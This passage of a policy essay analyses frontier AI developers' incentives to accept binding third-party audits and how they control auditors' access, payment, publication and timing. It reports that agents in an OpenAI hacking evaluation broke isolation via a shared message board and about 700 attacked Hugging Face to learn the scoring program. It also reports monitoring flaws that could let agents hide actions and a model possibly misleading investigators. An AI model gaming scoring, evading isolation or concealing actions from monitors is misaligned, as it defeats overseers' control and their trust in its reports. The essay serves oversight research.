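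More burdensome practices seem to spread less. thezvi reports that Amodei, replying to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, said that as far as he knows Anthropic is still the only frontier developer that restricts sales to companies under Chinese control. Its strict biology filters have not caught on either. Detailed risk reports have spread further, and thezvi has found useful ones from OpenAI and occasionally from Google. These reports take staff time and can be embarrassing, but they don't usually delay a product. A binding audit that delays training runs is more like the practices that rivals have declined to copy. The sample is small, though, and Amodei chose his examples to show what Anthropic had sacrificed, so he had no reason to include burdensome practices that everyone now follows.

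The claim about recruits rests on Amodei's own account. thezvi points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a responsible practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, and the companies they turn down would then overestimate how much recruits care about such practices.

The race to the top can also be a reason to refuse an audit. Amodei believes a company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, though he concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. If he is right about standards, a developer that falls behind because of an audit loses some of its influence. Calvin criticizes a comment Anthropic made after the White House signing in September, "you can't do safety from second place". By that logic, Anthropic could reject any safeguard that would make it lose the lead. But Amodei also writes, in a passage thezvi quotes, that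 nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

### Why a developer would ask for a law

A law that binds both developers moves each of them from $0 to $0.14 billion. A developer can therefore refuse to be bound alone and still sincerely campaign for a law that would bind it, just as a fisherman can support catch limits without cutting his own catch while other boats carry on. A law also avoids the antitrust risk that competitors may face if they agree among themselves to delay their products.

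A developer gains most from such a law if it is already the only one bound by audits, because the law turns its loss of $0.10 billion into a gain of $0.14 billion. The law costs its unbound rival $0.10 billion, so the rival should oppose it.

Companies may also ask for a mandate for less public-spirited reasons. A large company may want a rule because smaller rivals will find it harder to afford compliance. It may want a mild federal law to replace stricter state laws (preemption). Or it may expect a law anyway and want to write the standard itself. US Vice President J.D. Vance said on 14 September that he was uneasy that frontier companies were asking for rules, according to the partisan newsletter amuseonx.

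Audits and preemption of state law have often been proposed together. In June 2026 a bipartisan bill in Congress combined twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A developer that supported the bill might have wanted either the audits or the freeze.

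### What developers have asked for

OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules in early September 2026. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists independent assessment among its requests, along with tests that a model would have to pass before release. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that on 15 September the company backed a specific federal mandate for third-party audits for the first time. The mandate is part of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as saying of the verification scheme that "we can support it". OpenAI supported parts of the bill without endorsing all of it, which leaves it free to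 bargain over the rest.

Google, Meta and xAI have been less specific. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk of xAI both expressed support for Amodei's September plan. Supporting a three-step plan to slow down doesn't commit either company to a particular audit law, though Diario Libre's headline names Google DeepMind as a supporter of mandatory external audits. All three companies signed the voluntary White House document on 29 September.

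Meta has also cut its political spending. It put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to a report quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* by thezvi, who describes the money as anti-regulation. Spending less against regulation does not amount to asking for an audit. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

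Anthropic has made the most detailed proposals, and they have changed. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which sets out the duties it thinks governments should impose on frontier developers. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarise it. On 30 November, Amodei published his five principles, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) itemises.

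| | June framework | Leaked draft bill, October | Five principles, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | Independent evaluators; an agency could rate them and assign the best at random | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the developer may pay directly | Government staff or licensed private organisations, including evaluators embedded at every frontier company |
| When the government can block a model | Several options, including after an evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe | A judge agrees that there is an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | An agency finds an unacceptable risk, or the model is too capable for its safeguards |
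| State laws | Stay in force unless Congress passes something at least as strong as the framework | Give way on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Stay in force in most areas, with federal law as a minimum |

The November principles also include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future frontier models. Making this a legal requirement would produce the game's favourable outcome, because every frontier developer would have to wait and no American rival could take advantage of the delay.

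### Reading the leaked draft

The leaked draft is useful evidence because Anthropic did not write it for the public. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces Calvin's comments on it. He objected most to the combination of two provisions, one that would stop states from suspending an AI model and another that would let the federal government do so only in an emergency that was hard to prove. He argued that this would leave the country less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, noted that the draft did not meet the condition for preemption that Anthropic had set in June.

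Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, thought the draft pretty reasonable overall and better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information. But he criticised it for not requiring auditors to hold a government licence, arguing that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. He asked whether Anthropic, which might trust itself to pick a good auditor, would trust OpenAI to do the same.

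Bullock's question is a good test of the sincere reading. An audit law solves the game only if the rival's audit is about as strict as one's own. If OpenAI could hire an auditor who approved everything, the law would in effect bind only Anthropic. A company that wanted the law for this reason should insist that someone other than the developers license or assign the auditors. Anthropic suggested this in June, left it out of the draft, and came back to licensing in November.

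Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft lacked some of what the company wanted and that it was still working out how to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. He defended the high bar for blocking a model as a protection against abuse of power. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about such abuse after its conflict with the Pentagon, and Bullock agreed that a president who disliked a company could misuse a power to shut down its AI models.

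The draft would also have taken powers away from the states. Fear of the president doesn't explain this, since someone who distrusts the federal government would normally want the states to keep their powers. Cimino said the reason was that some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law that leaves state rules untouched. He promised to revise the draft so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

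Amodei replied to Calvin later that month. According to thezvi, he accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but he rejected the broader charge and listed choices that had lost the company money or political goodwill. For example, he said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's AI transparency law, than the one that passed. Anthropic backed SB 53 in September 2025 although it preferred federal rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. A company mainly trying to escape state regulation would probably not have done that. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so supporting it committed Anthropic to much less than a binding audit would.

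The sincere reading explains fairly well why Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a mandate. The strategic readings better explain some of the terms Anthropic drafted, especially the preemption of state audit rules. The November principles fix most of what the critics disliked. But Amodei published them after an election that favoured regulation, so Anthropic may have changed its mind or simply adjusted to the new Congress.

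Some future choices would separate the explanations more clearly:

- A developer that wants a law to restrain everyone should support an audit bill with no preemption in it. One that mainly wants to get rid of state laws should lose interest.
- It should accept auditors whom it did not choose, provided its rivals have to accept them too.
- It should back duties that it does not already meet. A company that proposes its current practices as the legal minimum raises its rivals' costs and barely touches its own.
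- It should keep supporting a bill once the bill is likely to pass.

For now, a developer can endorse a strict bill and reasonably expect never to have to obey it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects that an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

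A sacrifice that a company makes alone is better evidence than an endorsement, if outsiders can verify the sacrifice. Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. One critic, quoted by Hot Air, replied that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. An embedded evaluator with access to planning documents might be able to determine which account is right.

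### Whether audit rules protect large companies

Critics often say that audit mandates entrench the companies already ahead. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), who represent Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in start-ups, argue in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* that without start-ups a few rich companies will control the market. amuseonx compares an audit mandate to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, every appointment takes nine months, and an engineer whose design fails never learns why. The shortage of inspectors works much like a ban. A company with billions in revenue can keep an auditor on retainer, while a laboratory of twelve engineers has to wait for one.

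The usual reply is that a law can exempt small developers. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of computing work) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hot Air objects that today's leading models use about a hundred times that much computing. This would be a serious flaw if computing were the only criterion, but the laboratory of twelve engineers would stay exempt until it also passed one of the two financial thresholds.

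The audit fee is also small for a developer of that size. Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for the most basic audit equals 0.12% of $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act's most demanding duties start at $5 billion in revenue, and amuseonx accepts that they would not fall on a "garage lab".

Size thresholds don't shorten the queue for auditors, which a growing company would face just after crossing the threshold. If its training run had to wait three months for an available auditor, its losses could easily be many times the audit fee. amuseonx suggests publishing waiting times and letting developers carry valid results from one auditor to another. Both would help, as would training more auditors before audits become mandatory.

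Hot Air complains instead that most people able to audit frontier models belong to the same AI safety movement as Anthropic, so a mandate would in effect let Anthropic's friends inspect its competitors. The article is hostile and offers little proof that these ties would bias an audit. Still, a small field makes conflicts of interest more likely, and a rival could reasonably ask for an auditor with no ties to Anthropic. The June framework would require evaluators to certify their independence and suggests that they disclose their funding and shareholdings.

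Exempting small developers also has a drawback that the incumbency objection leaves out. Any exempt company could be the free third developer in the game. If it can sell a model good enough to take customers from the large developers while they wait, the audit costs those developers more and more of the public ends up using unaudited AI. A sensible threshold would exempt only companies too small to do this, and legislators would have to keep moving it as training got cheaper.

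### Competition from China

American law can't make a developer in Beijing pause its training runs. Hot Air argues that Amodei's proposals would therefore slow American companies but not Chinese ones. It cites Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 4 November that came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. It adds that many American companies already depend on Chinese models, which are up to 30 times cheaper, and that no Chinese company would admit Western auditors.

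In the game, the strength of this argument depends on how many customers would leave during an audit. The two bound developers benefit from their agreement as long as the delay costs each of them less than $0.20 billion. A ranking on one index is weak evidence of how many customers would leave. If Chinese models are so much cheaper, customers who still pay for American ones presumably have a reason, such as quality or security, and many would probably wait a few weeks. Others might switch permanently.

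The argument also has a national version, in which the danger is that China builds very powerful AI first. Amodei takes this seriously enough to reject a pause, but thezvi summarises his view as being that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions. One of those ways is controlling exports of advanced chips. In the game, slowing the outsider reduces the business it can take during a delay, so a developer can ask for both export controls and mandatory audits without contradiction. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, although Amodei says that supporting the controls has caused problems with business partners on whom the company depends.

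An agreement that included China would deal with the problem more directly, but the first Chinese reactions were negative. A foreign ministry spokesman answered Amodei's September essay by warning against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes developing technology that would let countries that distrust each other verify an agreement. It also says that policy should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories and countries, which is what happens when a developer is bound and its rivals are not.

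Chinese competition is a stronger argument against long delays than against audits in general. An audit that takes place during a training run and ends when the run does adds little delay unless the auditor finds a fault. A three-month wait after every run would give a Chinese rival much more time to catch up.

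## Control over the auditor's access and findings

A developer that would rather not be bound by audits can let auditors in and still control who they are, who pays them, what they see, what they publish, and when anyone else learns of their findings. It can give a respectable reason for each kind of control, so outsiders may not notice that it has refused anything.

The payoff model shows the attraction. In the base case, the developer refused because being bound cost it an extra $0.3 billion and earned only $0.2 billion in trust. Suppose it accepts the audit but negotiates so narrow a scope that the chance of an adverse finding falls from 20% to 5%. The extra cost of being bound drops to $0.075 billion. If customers can't tell a narrow audit from a thorough one, the developer still earns the $0.2 billion and comes out $0.125 billion ahead, with a training run exactly as risky as before.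 (These figures are as invented as the earlier ones.)

A developer that controls what its auditors publish can reduce L, its own loss from ignoring a finding, because customers can't leave and victims can't sue over a finding they never hear of. If secrecy cut L from $0.5 billion to $0.1 billion, the extra cost of being bound would rise from $0.3 billion to $0.38 billion, because ignoring findings would cost the developer less. A binding audit is therefore more costly for a developer that can edit its auditors' reports.

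### What the auditor may see

The fullest record of how access works in practice comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, AI models that do long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

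OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the other one, on whether the design of the exercises had contributed to the attack. The seven questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour, which is probably where an auditor of training would want to start.

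OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although it has said that its agents used unsanctioned message boards in training from May and kept compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The investigators expected to spend two days on site. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, that it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. In their drafts, the investigators asked how OpenAI had built this set and noted that it might be incomplete. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, and again on 15 and 16 August, when it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Until that last visit, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage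 in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

The three investigators never had direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators wrote that they could not rule out that Sol had misled them. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth roughly $400,000.

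OpenAI was free to refuse when the investigators asked for more data. It provided the data, and they praised it for doing so. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, the report would have relied on less than a quarter of the transcripts, all from a sample OpenAI had picked. The final data was fairly complete, although Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study". (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) METR estimates that the agents in the data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

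### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. If Faculty's findings displeased Anthropic and harmed the partnership, Accenture could lose much more than the audit fee.

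None of this shows that Faculty will be lenient, and a consulting firm has a reputation to protect. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical". But if Faculty's report is favourable, readers won't know whether that reflects Anthropic's practices or Accenture's other business with the company. The same report would earn Anthropic more trust if it came from a firm that had no other business with it.

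OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on results, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). That rule stops a company from buying a particular answer, but an assessor may still hope for another contract.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and doesn't seem short of money. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. However, METR acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (units of model use). METR could pay for the tokens itself, but only the developers can give it access to their unreleased models.

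In a footnote, the Hugging Face investigators write that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell what those calls were, so they can't judge whether the changes were trivial.

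The pressure is hard to resist because even an honest evaluator who cares only about public safety might soften one report slightly to keep access for the next five investigations. The footnote's admission is commendable, since an evaluator that makes no such admission may simply be less candid. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

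A developer that chooses its auditing organisation may also control which people that organisation sends. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team under several of its agreements. Reuters also learned that the companies had discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would help keep secrets from rivals, but it would also make the evaluators more dependent on one company and less able to compare its practices with those of others. A developer would lose most of this control if somebody else assigned its auditors.

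### What the auditor may publish

OpenAI's contracts have given it considerable control over what assessors publish. Excerpts it released in November 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. The excerpts also define confidential information to include unreleased models, their outputs, and any work an assessor produces by using them, so an assessor's own findings about an unreleased model are confidential.

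The approval requirement still applied the following summer. METR (2026) noted at the start of its June summary of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A communications team is responsible for the company's image, so its review may go beyond the trade secrets a legal team might check for.

The terms for the Hugging Face investigation were more generous. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. They could also tell readers whether OpenAI had made any redactions that were important to their conclusions but not described in the text. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

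At about the same time, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood were testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had done so, although the same two nonprofits could disclose redactions in their other report from their work at OpenAI that summer.

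In September 2026, evaluators set out minimum conditions in an open letter. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to AI companies, and be protected from retaliation. It also argues that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses, a condition Accenture doesn't appear to meet.

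In their talks with evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI insisted on strict editorial control until at least 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. One measure under discussion was having company employees watch the embedded teams work. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic replied that the claim that it sought significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. This denial was narrow, since Anthropic also said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators.

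OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions. That may well have been its position in October, but it doesn't fit the approval that METR needed in June or the terms of the monitoring review in the summer.

A week after the talks shifted, Anthropic described three levels of access for evaluators, which Reuters summarised. Evaluators with the least access carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR has the highest level, which adds employee-like access, and six METR staff use Anthropic's hardware and offices. SecureBio has the lowest level while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons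 chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access after that review.

A probationary period makes sense for a company that is about to share confidential information with outsiders. The drawback is that an evaluator can publish only what Anthropic approves until it has earned the right to publish unwelcome findings.

### The employees who talk to auditors

An evaluator needs employees to point out what the documents leave out. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR investigators.

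The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. A week later, OpenAI fired all three researchers.

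OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its decision had nothing to do with their safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said it had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It did not describe the breach and said it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

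The researchers call the stated reasons a pretext. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing company secrets. The researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

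Wang says the company told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email, although she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. But the spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

Zvi, who writes the thezvi newsletter, says in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers. But the outsiders hadn't seen OpenAI's evidence. The public record doesn't settle whether the company discovered a serious breach that it can't properly discuss or punished people for helping an investigation that embarrassed it.

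Either way, other employees may now say less to auditors. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable, because employees who don't know which conversation lost him his job can best protect their own jobs by avoiding such conversations altogether. He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also help if OpenAI's account of events is right, because employees would know in advance which channels and subjects are off limits. Anthropic has partly done this by saying that employees should share information with METR except in listed categories.

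### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

The table combines details from Mother Jones with Zvi's long quotations from the terms OpenAI agreed with its four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | Task | Length or extent | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, researchers whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, subject to redaction and attestation |
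| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents, and researchers whom OpenAI approves | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
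| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by studying models' inner workings | Continuing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. NPR reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list, whereas an employee can talk to any colleague. Only weeks after the three dismissals, an unlisted employee with a concern would therefore have to reveal it to OpenAI before an assessor could properly hear it.

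Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can see Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". IP protection could cover most confidential research material.

METR had said in October that it wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. Within the one run, METR sets its own priorities and decides which experiments to pursue. A further METR study of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

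The agreements come closer to the editorial independence that OpenAI also promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms improve on contracts that required approval for the whole text.

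Under a further rule, called attestation, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, which is fair, since an engineer can be wrong about something outside their own team. But it can also keep important facts out of the report. In a hypothetical case, an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and the only records are in systems that Apollo can't see. If OpenAI refused to confirm this, Apollo couldn't publish it. Apollo could report the refusal, but readers would have to guess whether the missing information mattered.

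The work is also temporary, whereas the plan Altman was answering called for ongoing access. Zvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main thing embedded evaluators were meant to check. Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an audit of it. Zvi also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

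OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects these relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Some groundwork did exist, as METR (2025) had contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, though it isn't specific to embedded work. OpenAI also connects the agreements to the White House Accord of September rather than to Altman's promise. The accord is one page long and doesn't specify how independent reviews should work, so it is much easier to satisfy than the promise.

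Korbak thinks "employee-like access" was "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to drop quietly. Zvi is glad the work is happening at all, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow it, and hopes the pilot will lead to more. If OpenAI meant the pilot as a first step, its next agreements should cover more than one run and let assessors approach employees freely. Repeating the present limits would make Korbak's reading much more plausible.

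### When people hear about a finding

If a developer can delay an audit finding for long enough, the delay can have the same effect as suppressing it. Suppose a 100-day training run uses computing power at a constant rate, and an auditor discovers a serious fault on day 40. The table shows how much of the run remains if nobody acts until a review of the finding is over. For illustration, it assumes that the run's computing costs $1 billion and that the only way to fix the fault is to start again.

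| Length of review | Day when the review ends | Computing power still unspent | Spending lost by starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60% | $0.40bn |
| 45 days | 85 | 15% | $0.85bn |
| 90 days | 130 | None; the run ended 30 days earlier | $1.00bn |

With L at $0.5 billion, as in the base case, the developer would restart the run on day 40 without anyone forcing it, because ignoring the fault would cost more. By day 85 it would press on. The fault is the same on both days, and the delay alone has made it too expensive to fix. (The table leaves out the cost of a late release. If engineers could repair the fault without restarting, obeying on day 85 would be cheaper.)

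The harm from delaying an audit's findings depends on who is waiting for them. The developer needs them immediately because it decides whether to pause the run, change a reward environment or restrict the model's internal use. Developers usually hear first. For example, in its early 2026 pilot exercise, METR wrote a private report for each participating developer before it published anything.

A regulator with the necessary powers could order a halt, block a release, or warn other developers whose models might have the same fault. If it has to wait 90 days in the example, it will be too late to stop the run, and it can only deal with the finished model. OpenAI's contract excerpts from 2025 require assessors to hold confidential information in strict confidence, and one makes an exception for disclosures required by law or a court. An assessor under such terms could answer a regulator's legal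 demand but couldn't volunteer a finding, and a regulator is unlikely to ask about a fault it hasn't heard of.

A developer can fix a fault before the public learns of it, but until then it faces no pressure to do so from customers deciding whether to buy its model, investors deciding whether to fund it, or voters deciding whether to support a new law. METR and Redwood finished their review of OpenAI's monitoring system on 11 August, and the public summary appeared 72 days later, on 22 October. In between, Altman made his promise about evaluators and the White House signing took place. People judging those commitments didn't yet know that outsiders had found ways around OpenAI's monitoring.

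OpenAI had a good reason for some of this delay, because describing a weakness in a monitoring system before fixing it could help someone exploit it. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published.

Developers aren't responsible for every delay, since careful reviewing takes time. METR's reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, so a customer who relied on the report in September still had to do so without the reviews.

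A developer can also change a model too late for testers to check it. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers working for it had confirmed the fix. Its statement may have been accurate, but the public could not check it.

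An audit contract could set different disclosure rules for the developer, the regulator and the public. The auditor could tell the developer and the regulator about an urgent finding on the same day, and the developer could then have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to object to details in the public version. Without a time limit, the developer could dispute redactions indefinitely, which would give it something close to a veto over publication. In October, METR proposed terms for embedded evaluation that included timely publication and private interviews with staff.

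### The developers' case for keeping control

Developers are right that the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets investigators check it for signs of deception. Some AI researchers are working on designs that reason for longer while writing down less. The details of such a design could be worth a great deal to a rival, and they also determine whether anyone can monitor the model.

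Anthropic's agreement with METR puts model architecture off limits because of the risk of leaks. This restriction makes it harder for an evaluator to judge whether monitoring will keep working in the next model, but access to the architecture would make the evaluator an attractive target for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an API key for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

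Publishing a finding at once can also be dangerous. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control of the computer systems the agent could reach, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI made this public in September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). If CAISI had published working instructions in July, it would have given criminals the attack before OpenAI could respond.

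ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's AI Safety Institute, suggests that the public should get enough detail to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments should get more, and developers may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it. It advises evaluators to hold back attack methods and test questions that could end up in a later model's training data, and to disclose their relationship with the developer. On this view, the danger of publishing is a reason to keep some findings from the public for a while, but a weak reason to keep them from a regulator that can keep them secure.

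Better technology could resolve some conflicts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test that used secure computation, which lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. The computation itself took just over a minute. The paper also quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that, in another arrangement, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". These methods suit tests with fixed questions and scores, but they would help much less with the work of an embedded evaluator, who reads training records and follows up on whatever looks odd.

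A developer can show an outside reviewer the full evidence and let her tell readers whether the redactions matter. Anthropic did much of this in 2025, when METR (2025) reviewed its report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The company gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own staff, written answers and interviews with key employees. A reviewer with this access can warn readers that something important is missing without revealing what it is. Readers can't check the hidden evidence themselves, and they have less reason to rely on the reviewer the more the developer controls whether she is invited back.

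## Terms that the developer can rewrite

A developer may give up control over its auditors' access and reports but keep the right to change what it has promised to do about their findings. It will be most tempted to use that right just after an auditor finds a fault that is expensive to fix.

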